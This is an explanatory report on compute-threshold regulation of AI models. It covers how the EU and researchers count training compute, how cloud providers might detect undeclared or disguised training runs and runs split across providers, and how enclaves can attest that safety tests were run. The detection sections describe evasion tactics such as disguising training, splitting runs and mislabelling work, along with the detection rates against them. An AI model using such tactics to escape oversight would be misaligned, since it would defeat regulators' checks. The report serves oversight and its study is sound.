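If a developer trains on unpublished data that a model generated, the European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including those used for data the developer threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the operations for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the ten. Developers need not count the operations used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

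Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any synthetic data that another developer could reuse, so that a company that generates its own data is treated the same as one that buys it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the recital, which explicitly names synthetic data.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission does not require developers to count the teacher's training, but its rule on synthetic data probably does cover the operations a teacher performs to produce unpublished examples. Erben and colleagues take nearly the same position. They count the operations a teacher performs to give the student detailed probabilities for each word, but not the training of a teacher whose parameters stay fixed. They also list distillation among the problems that need more thought.

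The omission can be large. *GPAI Consultation*, a reply to the European Commission from the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that exists specifically to train smaller ones.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, most of the computation can go into the model's attempts at a task rather than the updates that follow. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues count both, because the games depended on the model's state at the time.

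The European Commission has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its general rule should cover the computation used to generate the model's attempts as well as to update the model. The Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score the attempts. Erben and colleagues would count that training only if the auxiliary and main models improve each other during training.

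#### Merged models

A developer can create a model by averaging the parameters of several models or by assembling existing ones. The European Commission includes the computation that trained the parameters being combined in the new model's total. Erben and colleagues add nothing for averaging checkpoints from a single run. For several specialised models trained from one base model, they count the base once and add the computation for each specialisation. For a mixture of experts assembled from existing models, they count only the largest model.

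A system combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under theirs. They argue that combining models seldom creates abilities that none of the models had alone. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide computation, and say they would revisit it if that happened.

#### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Tarn could not apply this rule to a customer without knowing how much computation trained the original.

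Erben and colleagues count further training, since it updates the parameters, but leave open when a modified model becomes a new one. Their figures suggest that a third of the original training compute is a very high threshold. Tuning the Tülu 405B model to human preferences took the Allen Institute for AI about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training compute, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was small, but Erben and colleagues warn that similar techniques can greatly improve a specific capability, including one that matters for safety.

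#### Safety work

The European Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming from the compute count as purely diagnostic, and Erben and colleagues exclude them because they change no parameters. This exclusion matters for any law that requires testing above a compute threshold, because a developer just below the threshold could otherwise cross it by testing more.

Safety *training*, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, changes the model's parameters, and it counts under both rules. Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption because such training can also make a model more capable, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

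### The seven principles of Casper and colleagues

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting much more computation, because they expect developers to arrange their work to take advantage of whatever the rules leave out.

| Principle | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the way to the finished system | Moving work into stages that look separate from training, especially into a teacher model |
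| Leave out what went into existing open resources | Unworkable record-keeping about material that is free to everybody |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Discouraging safety work |
| Accept reasonable estimates | Demands for exact figures that do not exist |
| Require an itemised report | Exemptions and estimates that nobody can check |
| Set independent thresholds for cost and for computation | Escaping one measure by shifting to the other |
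| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Rules that fall behind the technology |

The first principle counts failed runs and the training of teacher models. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model from which the company partly distilled V3. The example may be weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek made R1 by training a version of V3 further. Erben and colleagues put that extra training at about a fifth of R1's total, so including it would have raised V3's figure by perhaps a quarter. Leaving out a teacher like Behemoth, which is much larger than its students, matters more. The Commission's final guidelines do not count teacher models, though according to Casper and colleagues the draft did.

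The exemption for open resources would create its own loophole. A developer could publish a half-trained model, reuse it as an open resource and count only the second half of the training. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting any resource that the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard.

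A developer that pays people to write training data spends money but uses no computation, while one that has a model write the data does roughly the opposite. The duties would apply to both if exceeding either a computation or a spending threshold triggered them. California's SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, so a developer could have avoided it by staying below one of them.

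Unlike Erben and colleagues, Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude safety training from the count if they justify in an auditable report that it only reduces risk. Safety training seems to use little computation. Erben and colleagues estimate that one standard fine-tuning stage for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much computation as pre-training. An exemption for work on that scale would rarely bring a model below a threshold, and it would give developers and regulators another classification to dispute.

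### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose Larkfield trains a smaller model for sale in the EU. An older Larkfield model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters generates 3 × 10^12 tokens of text for the training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so this uses 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Larkfield keeps a tenth of the text and publishes none of it. The table gives computation in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears as 10.

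| Work | Amount | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Failed runs | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Training the older model | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Safety tests | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10.4** | **8.0** | **33.4** |

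The model exceeds the threshold under the Commission's rule but not under Erben and colleagues' rule. Both rules are defensible. The synthetic text improved the model, but another developer could have bought the same text without performing the operations used to generate it.

Small changes would alter the total calculated under the Commission's rule. If Larkfield only had to count the text it kept, the total would be 8.2. If it put the whole dataset online, the total would apparently fall to 8.0, even though the model would be the same.

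The European Commission also accepts any estimation method the developer believes is accurate within 30%. An honest estimate of 8.5 would be within that margin of the true 10.4. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking for a notice from every developer whose estimate is within 30% of the threshold, and settling the close cases itself.

### What only the developer can declare

Without access to the customer's code and data, Tarn cannot fill in most rows of that table. It does not know whether a person or a model wrote the training text, how much of the text the customer discarded, or whether the rest is public. It does not know whether the run began from random numbers or from somebody else's parameters, which of several runs ended up in the released model, or whether a fine-tuning job was meant to make the model safer.

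Erben and colleagues point out that hardware measurements cannot distinguish between techniques that run on the same chips. They also miss work on hardware that the developer does not control, such as queries to another company's closed model. The developer doesn't know the number of operations there either, so Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the number from the market price of computing power.

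The developer therefore has to declare all of this, but the provider can still use its meter to check the declaration. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports in which a developer would describe each activity, explain any exemption and show the calculation. If the developer also stated where each activity took place, Tarn could check that the items on its own chips added up to its metered total. For the original order, Larkfield would have to account for the full 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. It could still describe part of its training as a failed experiment, but it could not leave that part out.

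This is an argument for counting broadly, because the more exemptions a rule contains, the more the result depends on labels that Tarn can't check. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques, because a developer might have to run them on separate hardware to measure them separately, yet their own definition excludes failed runs. A project-wide count based on the first principle would come much closer to what the meter records. Its threshold would have to be higher, since Egan and Heim found that development as a whole can take two to four times the computation of the training run. It would also need a rule for a teacher model with ten student models, because adding the teacher's full computation to each student's count would greatly inflate every student's total. Casper and colleagues suggest that laws might apply to families of models or to developers instead of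 individual models, but leave the details open.

### The case for computation as a proxy

Regulators care about computation because they expect it to indicate what a model can do. The best evidence comes from scaling laws, statistical relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Erben and colleagues show results for 231 language models, in which larger training runs consistently led to better predictions of the next word. They add that the computation used to train leading models grew by eight orders of magnitude in a decade, while the models' abilities improved greatly.

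Developers can also estimate computation before a model exists, whereas they can only run capability tests afterwards. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows at least a week before the final pre-training run that it will exceed a threshold. Because large runs are expensive, the duty to test falls on companies that can afford it.

The relationship is much weaker for the abilities that safety tests look for. According to Erben and colleagues, computation correlates only weakly with average scores across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A regulator worried about biological weapons cares about a few specific tasks. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP in training is a reason to test a model on those tasks, but it is poor evidence of how well the model will do.

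### Where the proxy fails

Reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computation. Erben and colleagues attribute this to better data, more efficient model designs and new training methods, and cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples. A fixed compute threshold will therefore exempt increasingly capable models.

According to Erben and colleagues, developers have tended to use these savings to train larger models instead of cutting their computation. The most advanced models should therefore stay above the threshold, but a company that only wants to match an older model may be able to train below it.

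Using more computation after training can also improve performance. Models such as OpenAI's o1 reason at length before they answer, and can do better on hard problems with more computation per answer. The EU's rule covers computation before deployment, so it doesn't count this later use. Two customers can get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how much they spend. A safety test of such a model means little unless the testers state how much computation they allowed per answer.

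Training a model to reason in this way took little computation at first. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 improved disproportionately from post-training, which used a fifth of its computation. They say they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

Small models trained on the output of large ones are probably the hardest problem for a compute provider. Erben and colleagues report that models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard test of school mathematics. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much computation as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Erben and colleagues think that small models lack the flexibility of large ones across different subjects, but a malicious user may need only one subject.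 The provider could not use its records to tell such a job from thousands of harmless ones.

### First filters, revisions and capability tests

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points and reply that a threshold should only decide which models deserve a closer look. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In the EU, a developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue to the European Commission that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and is exempt from the extra duties once the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

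More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but regulators' limited capacity is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for the year to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They also expect abilities that are dangerous when they first appear to become less so as people build defences, which is another reason to raise the threshold. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute.

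A threshold that rises with the largest models does not track any fixed level of danger. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help somebody make a weapon this year, a more efficient model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might do so later, after the threshold has risen further above it. One counterargument is that testers will already have studied that ability in the larger models. This is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks, since companies can use the time to repair their software, but less so for biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare.

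In Europe, political pressure has favoured a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi found that the review had produced no commitment by April.

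Capability tests could catch some of what a compute threshold misses. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a model's benchmark scores with its declared computation. A model that scored unusually well for the computation declared would prompt an inquiry, which might reveal an undeclared teacher model, a false declaration or simply a clever technique. These short tests cost far less than a full safety evaluation, so a regulator could apply them to many models below the threshold. But they take place after training, so they cannot help a provider decide whether to supply a cluster.

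Frequent revisions would also create a practical problem for providers. Larkfield reserves its chips months ahead, and a new threshold or counting rule could turn an exempt run into a covered one on day 50. Erben and colleagues raise the same problem for a developer that chooses a training technique because the current definition excludes it. A workable law might fix the counting rules for each run on the day the developer files its notice, and apply any revision only to runs that begin later.

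## Recognising a training run, including one split among providers

Counting rules help only once a developer has filed a notice. A developer that wanted to skip testing could file nothing, or tell Tarn that it was using the chips to answer users' questions when it was training a model. Tarn would then have to recognise the run from the outside. If the developer had divided the run among several providers, each would see only part of it.

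### Signs of training

Recognising a training run means inferring from usage data what kind of computation a customer is running, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. The provider mainly needs to distinguish training from inference, and both from other work that can use the same chips, such as scientific simulation or graphics.

Training and inference both pass text through the model to produce an output, but training also works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes most of the computation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. Tarn doesn't know how much text its customers process, so it can't apply that ratio directly and has to look for other signs.

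In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load. The chips would exchange data in patterns that reflect how developers divide a model among them, and would have little contact with the internet. A public inference service exchanges data with its users all day, and its load rises and falls with demand. But a company that uses a trained model to process a large archive may also keep its chips steadily busy with little outside traffic.

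The number format is a weaker sign. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that low-precision numbers may be more common in AI than in other work, but rates them unreliable for separating training from inference, because developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. A monitor that checked whether values in a chip's memory kept changing might do better, since training repeatedly updates the parameters. Such a monitor could take up to three years to develop, according to the same report.

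### A four-step procedure

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could proceed as follows:

1. List the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed.
2. Collect labelled usage data from known workloads, real or simulated, on each configuration.
3. Use the data to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, and test how well they work.
4. For each customer using one of these configurations, check its identity, ask what it is running, compare the answer with the automatic classification, and investigate if they disagree or the classification is uncertain.

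The second step is probably the hardest, because Tarn would need examples of training on tens of thousands of chips, and few such runs exist. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their data. A developer might well object to Tarn using its run as an example.

### What the experiments measured

The best-known experiments used data from a supercomputer at MIT. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released logs of 3,430 jobs, labelled by the neural network each job was training, with ten types and 26 variants. The machines had two Nvidia V100 chips each, and the logs included seven sensor readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Given a minute of readings from the middle of a job, the best classifier identified the right variant 93% of the time. With the first minute, the same method was right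 82% of the time, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the network.

In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy above 95% by summarising each job's readings from start to finish.

Heim and colleagues cite the 95% figure as evidence that workload classification can work, but it only measures how well the classifiers distinguished one neural network from another. All the labelled jobs were AI training jobs, so the classifiers never had to tell training from inference or AI from other work. Weiss and colleagues also seem to have split their data by chip instead of by job. Recordings of the same job could have ended up in both the data used to train the classifiers and the data used to test them, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

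Rahman and Tajdari studied a question much closer to the one a regulator would ask. They carried out 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip, in machines with up to eight chips, and read nine built-in sensors once a second. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. When the work was not disguised, accuracy stayed above 99% even on a type of chip absent from the classifier's training data.

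Nearly half of the training runs in the study were deliberately disguised as something else. On kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, the classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy, or 92.2% including disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier. It detected between 43% and 87% of that last group. It detected at least 99.6% of attempts to hide training spread over several chips.

These sensors report through software, so whoever controls the machine could falsify the readings. This is less of a problem when the suspect is a customer using the provider's machine than when the suspect owns the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building the measurement into the chips or network switches to give more confidence that a report came from the right hardware.

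In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 instead of relying on the chip's own sensors. Using 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models not in its training data. They then recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested each kind with a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three kinds, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule designed to address that weakness raised the figure to at least 98%.

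The disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. With the same losses, Larkfield's 87-day run would take between 121 and 283 days and cost at least $65 million more in rent. A developer that badly wanted to avoid testing might still pay, though the delay could matter more than the money. The probe has drawbacks too, since Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

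### Why a large cluster may be different

Rahman and Tajdari's runs took about 117 chip-hours in total, while Larkfield's run would take more than 80 million. Nobody has published a comparable test on a cluster large enough for Larkfield's run, with real customers whose work the researchers did not choose.

Heim and colleagues made a similar criticism of the earlier experiments. Researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, probably with more uniform software and data than a cloud company would see. The signs of training also depend on the model's design and the training method, so providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

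Training may also come to look more like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may then stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because generating the model's attempts at a task resembles inference and can take up most of the computation. A classifier trained on ordinary pre-training runs might miss a large reinforcement learning run.

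Large scale also helps the provider, because thousands of chips working on one model have to communicate, and the provider can watch them for weeks instead of seconds. But more readings don't necessarily correct an error, since an unusual inference service that looks like training one day will probably look like training the next.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that providers run 10,000 large workloads in a year, that 20 of them are reportable training runs, and that the classifier mislabels 5% of the reportable runs and 5% of the other workloads. It would correctly flag 19 reportable runs and wrongly flag 499 other workloads.

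| | Reportable runs | Other workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 9,980 |
| Alarm | 19 | 499 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,481 |

Of the 518 alarms, fewer than 4% would be correct. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would still be about 305 false alarms for 20 true ones. They measured those rates on short stretches of activity, so the rates for whole jobs could differ. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could misclassify at most 0.2% of the other workloads.

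A perfect classifier of training would not be enough either, because most training runs are far too small to report. The provider should therefore first rule out workloads that are too small, using the upper limits on compute it can calculate from billing records. If this left 100 of the 10,000 workloads, including all 20 reportable ones, the same 5% error rate would produce 19 true alarms and four false ones.

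Customer declarations narrow the provider's search to undeclared runs. Suppose the developers of 18 of the 20 reportable runs declare them. Without the size filter, the classifier would then have to find two runs among 9,982 workloads, and would produce about two true alarms and the same 499 false ones. The proportion of correct alarms would be lower than before, but each correct alarm would identify a run that somebody had failed to declare. If a customer lies in a declaration, the regulator can also prosecute them for the false statement.

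Follow-up questions could then reduce the number of cases. If they cleared 95% of the innocent customers and mistakenly cleared 10% of the others, about 27 cases would remain, two of them real. An investigator could examine that many properly. Customers would have to provide new evidence, though, because one that lied in its declaration can repeat the lie. For example, a company that says it runs an inference service could show user traffic or contracts with business customers.

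How sensitive the classifier should be depends on what happens after an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to want as few missed runs as possible and a provider to want fewer false accusations. Heim and colleagues thought a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads only to a question, but not if it leads straight to a hold on the customer's chips.

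### Runs divided among accounts or providers

A customer might also divide a reportable run so that no single part reaches the threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers running the parts one after another, running them at the same time while they exchange updates, and disguising training as other work.

One method uses four signals: the total number of operations, the number per second, the speed of the connections between machines, and the amount of data that separate jobs exchange. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds the thresholds for all of the first three signals, and as "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two of them. For each customer, the method then adds up suspect jobs that follow one another, and suspect jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined number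 of operations, in total or per second, is too high, someone inspects the customer.

The speed threshold means developers gain little by dividing a run over time. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, and would set the threshold so that a run kept below it would take three or four years. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in three years requires about 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. They also argue that a developer disguising a run can only add activity to it, because the training still requires the same computation.

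This argument is persuasive about computation, but it brings back the false alarms. Because smaller jobs can add up to a large training run, Seferis and Fist suggest treating jobs as suspicious from around 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. Many more customers would exceed that level, and any large inference service would be treated as a possible training run. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training, but they would need to show that only a few companies exceed the lower threshold.

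Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, based on argument rather than experiment. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that those providers record the necessary data and know who their customers are, and that they share information about large workloads. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing only partly exists.

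The method also has no step for adding up the jobs of two companies that secretly work together, because it checks one customer identity at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that different cloud customers may all be acting for a single organisation. A regulator would then also have to compare jobs across customers, which means many more comparisons and more coincidental matches to investigate.

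### What providers would have to share

Heim and colleagues think a provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres, because it holds all the records. With several providers, somebody has to combine them. A workable minimum might look like this:

| Shared record | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| One identifier per corporate group, the same at every provider | Adding up orders that a company has placed with different providers |
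| Number and type of chips, dates, and estimated operations | Comparing the combined total and speed with the thresholds |
| The customer's declaration and the provider's classification | Setting aside work that somebody has already explained |
| Amount, timing and destination of data leaving the cluster | Finding jobs that may belong to the same run |

Seferis and Fist would use identifiers instead of legal names to protect customers' privacy. The identifiers would help only if each provider had correctly established who owns the customer. If Tarn recorded Larkfield's subsidiary as an independent company, the regulator would calculate the wrong totals.

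The providers could exchange these records directly, but they are competitors, and a rival could learn a lot from a list of Tarn's largest orders. Heim and colleagues warn of commercial sensitivities and possible antitrust problems. Reporting to the regulator would be safer. Subject to privacy law, the regulator could ask a provider about a particular customer without revealing what the other providers had reported. It would need records on customers well below the reporting threshold, because a divided run would otherwise never appear in its records.

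### Training across several sites

Data traffic between sites is most useful for recognising a training run when its parts are under different names, but newer training methods make it less informative. In conventional training, the chips share updates after almost every step. Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining the results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that these methods often reduce the exchanges by a factor of up to 500. Contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, over the internet and combined their results only once every 38 minutes.

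Seferis and Fist reply that even after a thousandfold reduction, training a frontier model would produce a lot of traffic at regular intervals. A copy of a model with 10^12 parameters takes up about two terabytes in 16-bit numbers, so uncompressed exchanges every 38 minutes would total about 75 terabytes a day in each direction. They concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication. They also doubt that the new training methods would work at frontier scale, since the experiments they cite used models of no more than a billion parameters.

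That doubt has weakened. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research trained models on groups of chips that work independently, without waiting for one another, and got results comparable to conventional training. The aim was to keep a run going when hardware fails, but the lack of synchronisation might also make the traffic pattern less regular. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

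Traffic between sites is also becoming normal. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have trained frontier models across several data centres. Seferis and Fist would treat any apparent training job that exchanges data with the outside as suspicious, but this rule would now flag honest developers too. Most of them could be cleared if each developer declared all the sites taking part in its run.

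Rahman concludes from a simulation that distributed training leaves a gap in enforcement that monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to close. The simulation concerns hardware that its owner has never registered, and it extrapolates far beyond published experiments. A developer renting from known providers would be easier to find, because each provider at least knows that it has rented out the chips.

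### Searching for undeclared runs

A regulator can also start with companies instead of workloads. Erben and colleagues suggest identifying everyone with access to enough computing power for a reportable run, then checking whether any of them has put a model on the EU market without notifying the authorities. Providers' identity checks would supply the names of large cloud customers. To identify companies that own their hardware, the regulator would need a map of large clusters.

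Some of that map is public. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. The regulator could fill in more by requiring owners to report their clusters and chip sellers to report large sales. It could also use satellite images and electricity-use data to find unreported clusters. Erben and colleagues would keep this more intrusive monitoring as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

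Finding the clusters large enough for such a training run is manageable because few companies have them and they are geographically concentrated. But most of the data centres and chip sellers are outside the EU, so the AI Office would depend on other governments for much of the information. A map of these clusters also goes out of date as companies move chips or build new sites, and it shows only who could have trained a large model.

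The regulator may need someone inside the company to tell it what the chips were doing. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting employees of both developers and cloud companies who report violations, and giving them secure channels for anonymous reports. The AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of its rules, but Erben and colleagues leave open whether that protection is sufficient. Rahman considers whistleblowing one of the most effective measures against hidden distributed training, along with tracking chips and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

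## Proving that a safety test was run on the right model

After a regulator finds a large training run, the developer still has to show that it tested the resulting model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought a compute provider could not confirm this from the outside, but they hoped confidential computing would one day let customers prove it.

As of late 2026, this works on a small scale. In August, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its proprietary models on protected hardware in Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions. Tarn could host a similar test for Larkfield and receive a signed record of it without seeing the weights or the questions.

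### Running a test inside an enclave

The protected hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the machine's operating system can't read an enclave's memory, debugging tools that could watch or alter a program don't work inside it, and it can produce an attestation, a signed document proving which code it is running.

Attestations rely on cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and finding a different file that gives the same string is practically impossible. Changing even one parameter in a trillion-parameter model produces a completely different string. A developer can publish a model's fingerprint without revealing the model itself.

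Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that ties a test result to a model's fingerprint. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure behind the Google pilot. If Tarn hosted a test of Larkfield's model, a combination of the two would go like this:

1. Tarn starts the enclave. Each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control, so the list of hashes covers everything that is running.
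2. The processor signs the list with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' public keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. Larkfield and the certifier each supply a fresh random number and check that the signed document contains it, which rules out an old recording. They then compare the hashes with those of software whose source code they have examined.
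4. If everything matches, Larkfield sends the encrypted model, and the certifier sends the encrypted questions and the program that scores the answers. Only the enclave has the key to decrypt them.
5. The enclave computes the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program. It runs the test and calculates the score.
6. It signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

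Tarn then has to check one signature and compare the fingerprints with those that Larkfield declared and the certifier registered. This requires no expertise in safety testing.

The third step assumes both sides can read all the code, but the software that runs a model and the certifier's scoring program may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Their software would check that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

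### Model sizes, slowdown and cost

The first trial, in 2024, was a rehearsal. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. Both were already public, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out. (OpenMined is the nonprofit that wrote the software for both this trial and the Google pilot.)

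Schnabl and colleagues used a more capable model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their enclaves, rented from Amazon, had no AI chips, so they ran the model on an ordinary processor and compressed each parameter to four bits to save memory. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while an unprotected GPU running a less compressed version produced 202. At those speeds, a test that generated 100 million tokens would take more than 20 months in the enclave and about six days on the GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times as much as the GPU's $0.12. Most of that difference came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without protection.

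The Google pilot used an Nvidia H100 with built-in protection. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body. The questions covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the extra computation.

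Larger models need several chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described GPU enclaves as confined to single chips, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes protection across up to eight of its Blackwell chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on one machine with eight of these chips. With protection, a model with 229 billion parameters ran about 3% slower on eight chips and 1.5% slower on four. Badly configured software increased the slowdown to between 30% and 40%. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential-computing company, but their figures are close to NVIDIA's.

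Some safety tests also examine a model's internal activity as it runs. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that protection slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use and by about a third when the testers recorded its internal activity. The recording tool prevents the chips from replaying a stored sequence of instructions, so the processor must send each instruction separately over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, think a better-designed tool could avoid part of the slowdown.

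Speed is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a model that fits on one machine. None of these trials tested a model spread over several machines, which Trask and colleagues name as their next milestone. The published safety tests were also simple, since the model only had to answer prompts. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network takes many steps and needs a simulated network. The testers would have to put that network inside the enclave or connect it through a channel that both sides had approved. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems substantial.

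### Who could still fake the result

An enclave protects the test from Tarn, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that a compute provider would need the manufacturer's help to defeat the protection. The lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so outsiders can't examine them. If the manufacturer's keys leaked, somebody could sign a false attestation that looked genuine.

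An attacker with access to the machine might also extract a chip's key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and that a valid signature does not show whether the key has been stolen. It therefore matters whose building the machine is in. If Larkfield's test runs at Tarn's data centre, Tarn rather than Larkfield has access to the machine, and Tarn has less motive than Larkfield to fake a result.

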